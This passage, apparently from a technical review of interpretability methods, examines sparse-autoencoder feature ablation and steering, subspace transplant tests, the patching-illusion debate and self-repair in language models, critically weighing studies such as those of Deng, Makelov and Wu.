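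The remaining features are linked into separate clusters, which Deng and colleagues call components. An earlier version of the work, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), reports around 70 components per prompt. Ablating two or three of them typically changes the output much more than ablating any of the others.

Automatic descriptions of the features were a poor guide to what a component does. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. Ablation was more informative. The model normally completes the prompt above with "Beijing" (97 percent). When one component is ablated, the top answers become Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so the model still names a capital but not China's. Ablating another changes them to "the", "China" and "Beijing", perhaps because the model still represents the country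 but no longer represents that the prompt asks for a capital.

Deng and colleagues treat these as the components for China and for "capital". To get a country's final component, they keep only the features that recur across prompts about its capital, currency and language. For a relation such as "capital", they keep those that recur across countries. Most country components begin in the first layer, while the relation components lie in the second half of the model or slightly earlier. Linked features in successive layers may just pass the same information forward, so a component can have fewer independent parts than features.

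### Installing another country and another relation

The steering test uses new wording, "What is the capital of China?", with an instruction to answer in at most two words. Deng and colleagues set the features of the unwanted components to zero and raise each feature of the wanted components by a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activation. When they replace China with Nigeria and "capital" with "language", the most likely answer is "English", with a probability of 75 percent.

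This example is less impressive than it looks, because installing only "language" and leaving China in place already gives "English" 20 percent, behind "Mandarin" and "Chinese". In a better example, the original question is about China's currency. After Nigeria and "capital" are installed, the model gives "Abuja" 70 percent and "Lagos", Nigeria's largest city, 25 percent.

The full test covered every switch among 10 countries and three relations. Deng and colleagues repeated it for translating 11 English words into three languages and for transforming eight verbs in five ways, such as past tense or antonym. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first five tokens.

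| Success rate | Switch the country or word | Switch the relation | Switch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, Gemma 2 2B | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 97% | 92% |
| Country facts, one feature per component | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, combining the two switches causes almost no extra failures. If the switches failed independently, both would succeed in $0.96 \times 0.93 = 89$ percent of cases, and the measured rate is 90 percent. For translation, the same calculation gives 74 percent, but the two switches interfere somewhat.

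The components are also fairly selective. When the components for one country question were ablated, the model still answered the other country questions and the verb questions correctly, and its translation accuracy fell only to 93 percent. The verb components are less selective, since ablating them reduced accuracy on country facts to 73 percent.

Groups did better than single features, although the single features did surprisingly well. In the third row of the table, each component is replaced by the one feature whose ablation changes the output most. The features that matter most under ablation aren't necessarily the best for steering, as Arad and colleagues found for features that detect a concept, so a better-chosen single feature might do more than this row shows. A group also pushes the hidden state at many layers, so its total push is larger at the same relative strength, which may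 explain part of the gap.

The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic for two other reasons. First, Deng and colleagues chose the steering strengths using the same prompts they report results on, and the useful range for countries is narrow. Success at switching the country falls from 96 percent at a strength of 0.1 to 54 percent at 0.2 and 22 percent at 0.25. Second, they replaced the hidden state at each layer with the SAE's output, which discards the reconstruction error. The good results on unrelated questions suggest that this does little damage by itself. But if the error contains some of the information about China, discarding it makes China easier to override than in a normal run.

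### Which tasks suit this kind of control

Country facts may work so well because adding scores is enough to find the answer. Suppose the Nigeria component adds 3 to the scores of "Abuja", "Naira" and "English", and the "language" component adds 3 to the name of every language. "English" then gets 6, and every other word gets 3 or less. Deng and colleagues similarly describe the components for country facts and translation as promoting words related to a country or words of a certain type.

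An antonym component cannot work this way because there is no general set of antonyms. "Fix" is a good answer for "break" but a bad one for "hide", the same problem as in Olah's example of black circles and white triangles. Switching the relation to "antonym" or "synonym" never succeeded, even when Deng and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each relation. Switching to "past tense" succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, and switching to "first letter" succeeded up to 88 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads, which move information between tokens, handle antonyms and the past tense instead.

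In some failures, parts mixed in unplanned ways. Replacing "fish" with "here" in a translation question made the model answer with the Spanish or German word for "sea". Replacing "fish" with "run" in Spanish gave the word for "river". In another case, the prompt called for an antonym of "break" and the intended answer was "Include" with a capital letter, but the model wrote "Exclude", so the relation that the intervention was meant to remove was evidently still active.

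The tasks cover a small part of what people ask of a model. Each question has two parts and a short answer. A request for a short Spanish poem about volcanoes has more parts, and each affects many words of the output. Deng and colleagues used only tasks that Gemma 2 2B already solved perfectly, and they chose the components by hand, with different rules for different tasks.

### What single ablations miss

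If several features can do the same job, ablating them one at a time makes each of them look unimportant. Suppose that later layers need a signal of at least 1 and that three features each supply 1:

$$g = \min(1,\; z_1 + z_2 + z_3)$$

With all three features active, $g = 1$. Removing any one or two of them leaves $g$ at 1, and removing all three reduces it to 0. This is the OR case from the earlier table with one more input. A researcher who ranks features by their individual effects would put all three at the bottom and might conclude that the model doesn't use the signal. Removing features in pairs from the full state would also show no effect.

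Searching for such groups by brute force is impractical because a dictionary with 16,384 features, the size Deng and colleagues used at each layer, has more than 700 billion possible triples. Their method narrows the search by testing features that are active together, which are likely to include interchangeable ones. But it links features only between neighbouring layers, and it removes general features before testing, so it would miss any redundancy that involves them.

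In the AND case, as with the yellow shovel, single ablations instead overstate each feature's importance. Single-feature effects alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a behaviour depends on one feature, several interchangeable ones, or a group whose features are all needed.

### Suppressing three features together

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* claims to have found such a group in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. Its three features are labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" (statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts") and "wonder". Their decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. The experimenters suppressed the features on six prompts, three about the model's interests and three practical ones: a tomato soup recipe, how a car engine works and how to change a tyre.

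Suppressing any one of the three features left the practical answers intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength damaged them. The recipe kept its layout, but some versions had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of ingredients and instructions. The explanation of the engine repeated "high-pressure" over and over. The paper concludes from this that the features can substitute for one another but are jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content.

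Three nearly perpendicular pushes also add up to a much longer one. Each feature's push has length 500 and their sum has length 955, while a typical hidden state on these prompts has length about 1,577. The experimenters therefore compared the joint edit with several other edits of nearly the same total length.

| Edit | Texts with placeholder codes | Variety of words, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
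| All three features | 7 of 72 | 0.56 |
| "Philosophy of mind" alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 0.65 |
| Five triples of unrelated features | 0 of 360 | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The placeholder codes are much more common with these three features than with random directions or other triples, so they depend on which directions are pushed. But they appear in only a tenth of the texts, and the confidence intervals for the joint edit and the stronger single edit overlap slightly. General damage to the text also occurs with unrelated triples. A separate detector for broken text, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged 4 percent of the texts for the original triple and 8 to 54 percent for the unrelated ones.

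The results from other models are also mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying three features together broke 58 percent of the practical answers, compared with none for one feature at the same strength and 1.7 percent for random pushes of matching length. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features together broke 21 percent, while suppressing one at the same strength broke none. A single-feature push as long as the joint one broke 12.5 percent and reduced the variety of words just as much. According to the paper, the joint effect holds in all three models at equal strength per feature, but only partly at equal total length.

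This kind of edit can't show whether the features are necessary for recipes. "Suppression" here means subtracting a fixed amount of each decoder direction at every token, whether or not the feature is active. The experimenters chose features that are more active on questions about the model's interests than on practical ones, so a recipe may hardly activate them. In that case, ablating them would remove almost nothing, while subtracting 500 of each produces negative amounts that the SAE could never assign. The results show that each push alone disrupts the model less than all three together. To show that the model uses the features interchangeably when it writes recipes, the experimenters would need to set the features' actual activations to zero, first separately and then jointly.

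### Single features that do matter

For other features, removing just one has a measurable effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined features that respond to a single word and its variants. These are the simplest case because there is little doubt about what each one stands for.

To find single-word features, Cho and colleagues compare each decoder direction with the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. They keep a feature if one word's embedding matches its direction much better than any other does. They then ablate the feature and record the change in its word's logit. For comparison, they ablate other features of the same SAE with similar activation strength. In 178 of 208 layer tests, ablating the single-word features lowered their word's logit significantly more than ablating the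 comparison features did.

The table also includes two measures of what happens inside the model. Cho and colleagues compute both with the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to intermediate hidden states. A layer passes the third column's test if ablations there significantly change the logit lens readout at one or more later layers. The last column gives the share of features whose word stays within about twice its original rank at the edited layer.

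| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant effect on the logit | Layers whose ablations affect later layers | Features whose word keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
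| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

"Necessary" is a strong word for these effects. Ablating a feature for a common noun or other content noun lowers the word's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6 percent. The effect is larger for numbers, where the logit drops by 0.52 and the odds fall by about 41 percent. It also grows with depth. With the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop is 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early ablations affect the word's logit less but disturb the later layers more.

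The measure is also narrow. A feature for "apple" is active on the token "apple", but the logits at that position predict the *next* token. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model becomes less likely to repeat "apple", which is only one thing the model might use the feature for. Part of the drop could also arise because the features were selected for resembling the word's embedding. Cho and colleagues compared them with other features that resembled the embedding to a similar degree, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

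They interpret the high percentages in the last column as redundancy, meaning that removing a Llama Scope feature does little because other features at the same layer still represent the word. But a word would also keep its rank if the removed feature had contributed only a small part of the signal. Telling these explanations apart would require removing the suspected substitutes as well.

The differences could also come from the models rather than the SAEs, because the Llama Scope results all come from Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and the others come from Gemma models. Comparisons within a single model are better controlled but show smaller differences. Across 627 pairs of features for the same word in two Gemma models, the BatchTopK features affected later layers more than the Gemma Scope features did. BatchTopK, like TopK, limits how many features can be active,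 while Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs have no such limit. Yet in a test that changed only the activation function, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features. The limit therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training recipe. Anyone who switches to a different SAE for the same model should measure its features' effects again.

### The same ablation in another dictionary

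Two SAEs trained the same way learn different features if they start from different random numbers, called seeds. If a feature belongs to the model, a second SAE should contain something whose ablation has the same effect. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that represent each small patch of an image as a vector.

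Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired every feature with a partner in each of the other four SAEs, so that the decoder directions of all the pairs agreed as closely as possible overall. For each pair, Li ablated the feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

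The sums are over held-out images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner whose ablation has the right effect at half the size only just passes, since $\epsilon$ is then $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

A feature of one SAE might also correspond to several features of the other, so Li tried two larger replacements, a sum of up to eight features and a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. Li fitted both on separate images to reproduce what the original feature adds at the edited layer.

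| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Passes with one partner, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Passes with up to eight features | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Passes with a weighted sum of all features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

The passes with one partner are not due to chance. When Li shuffled the partners among the trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, and none passed with SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random.

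Similar directions are not enough for a pair to pass. At the edited layer, the same error measure depends on three things: the cosine $c$ between the two decoder directions, the cosine $\rho$ between the two features' activations across patches, and the ratio $r$ of the overall sizes of those activations:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For equally strong features ($r = 1$), the error stays within 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. Two such features with identical directions therefore exceed this limit if their activations have a cosine of 0.8, which can happen when one also responds to other parts of the image. A rule based on this formula mispredicted only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 output results in each setting. In one persistent exception, the later layers increased the error from 0.18 at the edited layer to 0.45 at the output.

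The small gain from larger replacements is more surprising. The weighted sum rescued at most 11 pairs in any setting where the single partner was a poor match. If the second SAE had merely split a feature into several narrower ones, adding these together should have recovered it, so simple splitting can't be the main explanation for the failures. The result doesn't rule out every kind of regrouping, however. For example, the first SAE might have a feature for yellow shovels while the second has separate features for "yellow" and "shovel". Any weighted sum of those two that works on yellow shovels will also be active on lemons or on grey shovels, so it would fail the test even though the second SAE represents both parts.

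Li also trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images per setting, roughly a million patches or fewer, and more data might produce more stable features. The setting with the lowest pass rate has by far the most active features per patch, so that rate may be low partly because its SAEs are not very sparse. We don't know how often ablations would carry over between SAEs for language models. Li cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained from different seeds can recover the same subspaces even when they don't share the same single features.

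## How to test whether a small subspace carries a combined request

Two SAEs can learn different features that span the same subspace, so a test of concentration has to cover subspaces as well as sets of features. The request "Write a short poem about volcanoes in Spanish" combines a topic, a format and a language. If concentration holds, a few dimensions of the hidden state contain everything about all three that later layers use. To test this, researchers edit those dimensions and compare the effect with that of editing the whole hidden state or random subspaces.

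### Prompts that differ in one component

The test starts with a set of requests that covers every combination of topic, format and language. Five topics, four formats and three languages give 60 combinations, and each request has counterparts that differ from it in only one component, such as a request for the same poem in French. Each combination needs several wordings, since the subspace might otherwise encode the wording. The researcher records the hidden state for each prompt at one layer, usually at the last token, and sets some prompts aside for the final measurements.

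A simple way to choose a subspace is to take averages, as Makelov and colleagues did for the supervised dictionaries described below. If $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states, the vector for Spanish is the average over the Spanish prompts minus $\mu$. One vector per component then gives an approximation of the hidden state:

$$h \approx \mu + u_{\text{volcanoes}} + u_{\text{poem}} + u_{\text{Spanish}}$$

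With the same number of prompts per combination, the five topic vectors sum to zero, so they span at most four dimensions. The format vectors add at most three and the language vectors at most two, for a total of at most nine. But the averages for the 60 combinations can differ from $\mu$ in up to 59 dimensions. The other 50 can hold information specific to a combination, such as anything about Spanish poems that the sum of the "Spanish" and "poem" vectors doesn't capture.

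Researchers can also build the subspace from the decoder directions of chosen SAE features or the directions along which hidden states vary most, or find it by optimisation. The best-known optimisation method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the subspace until patching it changes the output as intended.

### Removing, keeping and transplanting

Let $P$ be the projection onto the chosen subspace, which keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace and drops the rest. The test uses three edits, where $h'$ is the hidden state from another request:

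$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{remove:}\quad & h \rightarrow h - P(h - \mu)\\
\text{keep:}\quad & h \rightarrow \mu + P(h - \mu)\\
\text{transplant:}\quad & h \rightarrow h + P(h' - h)
\end{aligned}
$$

The subspace is necessary for a behaviour if removing it eliminates the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when the model keeps only this subspace, or if copying the subspace's activations into another prompt produces the behaviour there.

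A subspace can pass one test and fail the other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used versions of these edits, replacing $\mu$ with zero in the first two. After seeing some examples, Llama 3.1 70B had to name a concept from its description, such as "raisin" for "dried grape". Keeping only 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions left performance almost unchanged in most layers. Removing those 1,180 dimensions lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, a drop of over 60 percent in its probability, but performance did not collapse. The subspace was nearly sufficient but not strictly necessary, presumably because other dimensions contain some of the same information.

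The effect of transplanting the subspace should also be compared with the effect of transplanting the whole hidden state at the same token. Even transplanting the whole state may not change the poem's language, because the model can still attend to the original request at earlier tokens as it writes. If transplanting the whole state switches the language in 60 percent of cases and transplanting the subspace switches it in 54 percent, the subspace accounts for 90 percent of the effect that can be transferred at that position.

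### What a random subspace would achieve

A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space contains, on average, a share $k/d$ of any vector's squared length, because the projection matrix $P$ averages to $k/d$ times the identity matrix over all such subspaces. For 50 dimensions out of 512, that share is about 10 percent. If the output responds linearly, transplanting a random subspace also produces $k/d$ of the full effect on average, so a chosen subspace has to beat that baseline.

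In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, that level differs a lot between models:

| Model | Dimensions in the chosen subspace | Share of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,180 of 8,192 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,221 of 5,120 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,250 of 4,096 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,292 of 3,584 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,537 of 2,048 | 75% |

The chosen subspace clearly outperformed random ones in the largest model. The gap was narrower in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B the random subspaces often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that smaller models rely on more diffuse representations. Subspace size may explain part of the pattern, since a random subspace with 75 percent of the dimensions should transfer most of any signal, but it doesn't explain why the chosen subspace did no better.

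A removal test should include a second control that removes a vector of the same length, as well as one that removes the same number of dimensions. This could be done by drawing random directions from among those with high variance. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so 50 well-chosen dimensions may account for 80 percent of the variance between prompts, while 50 random ones account for 10 percent. Removing the chosen ones would then do more damage even if their content were irrelevant. Xu and colleagues matched only the number of dimensions, and they acknowledge that their method favours high-variance directions.

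Testing a single subspace size also gives little evidence about concentration, so researchers repeat the test with larger subspaces and plot the effect against the number of dimensions. For random subspaces, the curve is roughly the straight line $k/d$. For well-chosen subspaces, it rises steeply and flattens after a few dimensions if the request is concentrated, but stays closer to the line if the request is distributed. In the 512-dimensional example, nine dimensions that transfer 90 percent of the effect would be strong evidence of concentration, since a random nine-dimensional subspace would typically transfer less than 2 percent. Researchers should also plot the removal curve. If nine dimensions are enough to transfer the effect but researchers have to remove 200 before the behaviour disappears, the model has copies of the information elsewhere.

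A threshold in the output or the variety of the prompts can distort these curves. Suppose the model writes Spanish whenever the Spanish signal has at least half its normal strength, and the signal is spread evenly over all 512 dimensions. Then transplanting 255 dimensions changes nothing and transplanting 256 changes everything, even though every dimension carries an equal share of the signal. Measuring log-probabilities instead of counting Spanish outputs shows the gradual increase. Prompt variety can change how many dimensions are needed. Two languages differ on average by a single vector, so one dimension may be enough to switch between them, while distinguishing the 1,854 concepts in Xu and colleagues' dataset may take hundreds. Xu and colleagues tested subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions in Llama 3.1 70B and found that the effects of patching and removal kept growing, even beyond the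 1,180 dimensions that their statistical criterion had selected.

### Scoring the parts and the combination

A researcher can test whether a subspace carries the whole request by copying the activations in that subspace from a request for a Spanish poem about volcanoes into a request for a French letter about glaciers. The two requests must differ in topic, format and language, because any component they shared would count as a success without any transfer. A judge then scores whether each output matches the first request on each component, and on all three at once.

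The last score is needed because very different results can have the same scores for the parts:

| What the outputs look like | Topic | Format | Language | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds are fully right, the rest fully wrong | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| The three components succeed independently | 67% | 67% | 67% | 30% |
| Every output has exactly two components right | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

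In the last row, the subspace carries each part, but the parts interfere with each other. The middle row is the baseline, and its last entry is the product of the three separate rates. Without this comparison, a combination can look more distributed than its parts simply because all the parts must succeed at once. If each of three components succeeds in 80 percent of cases, independence alone reduces the joint rate to 51 percent. Results on Deng and colleagues' country questions were close to independence.

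The nine-dimensional subspace from the averages allows a more specific test. Suppose it transfers each component separately but rarely all three together. If adding the 50 combination-specific dimensions fixes this and adding 50 random dimensions does not, the model would seem to use a code for the combination as well as the codes for its parts.

### One direction made of a hundred features

A signal can be low-dimensional without being sparse in the SAE's dictionary. Take 100 features whose decoder directions $q_1, \dots, q_{100}$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and suppose the model represents "Spanish" by their equally weighted sum:

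$$u = 0.1\,q_1 + 0.1\,q_2 + \dots + 0.1\,q_{100}$$

This vector has length 1, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. Removing ten of the features leaves 90 terms, and their component along $u$ is $90 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9$. The model retains 90 percent of the signal and may well keep writing Spanish. Projecting out the single direction $u$ removes the whole signal.

Whether this signal looks distributed or concentrated depends on whether a researcher ablates features or subspaces. A single direction controls Spanish in the model, but no feature in the autoencoder's dictionary matches it, so the signal is spread across many features.

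Conversely, if a model gives each of the 60 combinations its own feature, and these features are at right angles to each other, each prompt needs only one feature, but a subspace that works for all the prompts needs about 60 dimensions.

The order of removal also matters. Suppose 100 features are active and only the three least active affect the language. Removing the most active features first changes nothing until 97 are gone, and the resulting curve makes the signal look distributed when it isn't. Ranking features by their measured effect would put those three first, unless they are redundant and have an effect only when removed together.

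### Comparing SAEs with supervised dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues applied necessity and sufficiency tests to SAEs in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect-object task. Each prompt has three relevant attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name of the giver, and which of the two comes first. The task resembles a combined request because the model's activations have to represent several independent choices.

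The researchers first built a supervised dictionary by averaging activations for each value of each attribute. Three active features per prompt were enough to approximate the activations well. To change an attribute, they subtracted the vector for its old value and added the vector for the new one. At least 80 percent of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they patched in activations from a prompt that had the new value. This showed that the task allows precise edits with very few features, which gave them a standard for the SAEs.

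A reconstruction counted as necessary if deleting it, while keeping the reconstruction error, lowered the model's performance as much as replacing the whole activation with its average. SAEs trained only on prompts for this task did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary on both the sufficiency and necessity tests, though not disastrously. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse.

In the harder editing test, an algorithm chose which SAE features to remove and add to bring each prompt's activation as close as possible to the other prompt's. With the task-specific SAEs, two to six changes could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 changes or more, which sometimes replaced nearly the entire reconstruction. An edit that large is hardly different from patching the whole state, so its success is little evidence about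 the features.

Another control used task-specific SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. The web-text SAEs did only about as well as this control, which did much worse than the normally trained task-specific SAEs. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs extensively, so better-tuned ones might do better.

They also found a problem that could affect any combined request. One attention head used both names, and ablating either name's vectors had a similar effect on the output. The SAEs learned many features for the recipient's name but few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When they shrank the recipient's vectors, SAEs trained on the changed activations learned more features for the repeated name. If "Spanish" has a slightly longer vector than "poem", an SAE might similarly miss "poem", even though the model uses both.

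In that case, part of the request would be in the reconstruction error. To find out how much, a researcher can split the difference between two runs,

$$h' - h = (\hat h' - \hat h) + (e' - e)$$

and transplant the two parts separately and together. If the second part alone changes the format, the features do not carry the whole request.

### Compensation by later layers

Removing a subspace can have little effect because later layers compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads across ordinary text, but describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

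Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present before the ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 3. Ablating the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 rather than 10. The second neuron follows the same rule throughout, but the smaller drop makes it look as if the model repaired part of the damage.

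Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons in steps from its normal value to its opposite, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Of 81 components, 68 had contributions that changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. The 81 components are not a representative sample, because the researchers had selected ones that write words related to truth or falsehood.

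Their analysis also shows why the choice of replacement value matters. They measure an edit that sets an activation from $a$ to $v$ by its dose

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the activations for the true and the false version of the statement. A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Take a neuron with an activation of 6 on the true version and 2 on the false one, so that $m = 4$. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal. For the false statement, the dose is +2, so the "ablation" makes the signal twice as strong.

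The same can happen with a subspace, which is why the formulas above use $\mu$ instead of zero. But $\mu$ may not be the midpoint for a particular pair of prompts. Matched pairs, such as the same poem in Spanish and in French, let the researcher use the actual midpoint and try several doses. Holding the later layers at their original outputs can show how much of the effect those layers masked.

### Hidden states that never occur naturally

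All three edits can produce a hidden state that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, some patched states will fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the patched axes.

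They then compared natural states with states edited by three common methods, which were patching along the difference between two averages, replacing states with SAE reconstructions, and a variant of DAS. In each case, the edited states were further from the natural ones than the natural states were from each other. That need not invalidate a result, because the unnatural part may have no effect on later layers. But an unnatural state can activate a normally inactive route through the network, and the output may still look exactly as the researcher expected.

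Because the prompts are factorial, the researcher can transplant "Spanish" into the request for a French letter about glaciers, then compare the edited state with the state for a real request for a Spanish letter about glaciers. Grant and colleagues also added a training term to DAS that keeps edited states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the term reduced the divergence without lowering patch accuracy.

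### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a transplant can succeed through a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ by way of three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output.

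Suppose a researcher now transplants the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The two runs differ by 4 in the first number and by 0 in the second. The edit adds half the total difference to each, so the hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had transplanted the third number. This happens because the edit uses the difference in the disconnected first number to change the dormant second number, which affects the output.

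Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to search one layer's MLP for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Earlier work had found this MLP unimportant for the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream.

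| What they transplanted | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: one direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: one direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: that direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

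A reduction above 100 percent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means unreadable by the three attention heads that perform most of the task.

Transplanting the MLP direction has a substantial effect, although transplanting the entire MLP has none. Most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Using more dimensions does not prevent the problem, since the effect was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream and testing a subspace by more than its effect on the output.

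Subspaces built from differences between average activations should be less vulnerable to dormant directions than subspaces found by optimisation. Activations along a dormant direction are nearly the same on all the prompts, so subtracting one average from another almost cancels them.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the check for a disconnected part also rules out the third hidden number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. That direction has a disconnected part because a change in the second number can cancel a change in the third. With that part removed, transplanting from input 5 to input 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

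This calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as a proper subspace transplant requires, brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because any direction has the same connected part when there is only one output number. The check therefore still does not distinguish the two directions. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction in the toy network is artificial, since rotating the hidden numbers can swap the directions' roles.

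The criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent but flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. By this measure, lowering the right name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent already counts as a reduction of about half. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a model often spreads a signal over several components and that three effects of this size together would reliably change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force one answer and would probably not work for other facts.

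A successful transplant shows only that a subspace *can* control the output. Comparing it with a transplant of the whole component matters more for judging whether the model normally uses that subspace. If transplanting the subspace changes the output but transplanting the whole component does not, the effect needs another explanation.

Wu and colleagues also searched for the order of the names in the attention heads of the same layer. One direction in the heads' combined output produced the intended answer in about 48 percent of cases. No direction within a single head ever did, and a direction spanning the two most important heads did in fewer than 20 percent of cases. As with the sum of 100 features, the information fits into one dimension, but no small set of heads contains it.

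## What interventions show about concentrated and distributed computation

The evidence on whether a few dimensions can represent a combined request comes from related tasks: Sudoku, mazes, naming an object from its definition, finding paths through a tree, judging statements and solving word problems. Most of these require a model to combine several pieces of information. But the outputs are short or have a fixed form, so a small part of the hidden state may need to hold less information than it would for a poem.

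### Replacing whole states in a puzzle solver

The clearest case for distributed computation comes from a model that solves puzzles on a grid and doesn't process language. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied this 27-million-parameter network in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. For every cell, it keeps a high-level and a low-level hidden state, each with 512 numbers. The network runs for up to 16 steps. In each step, it updates the low-level states four times and the high-level states twice, then reads a complete answer from the high-level states.

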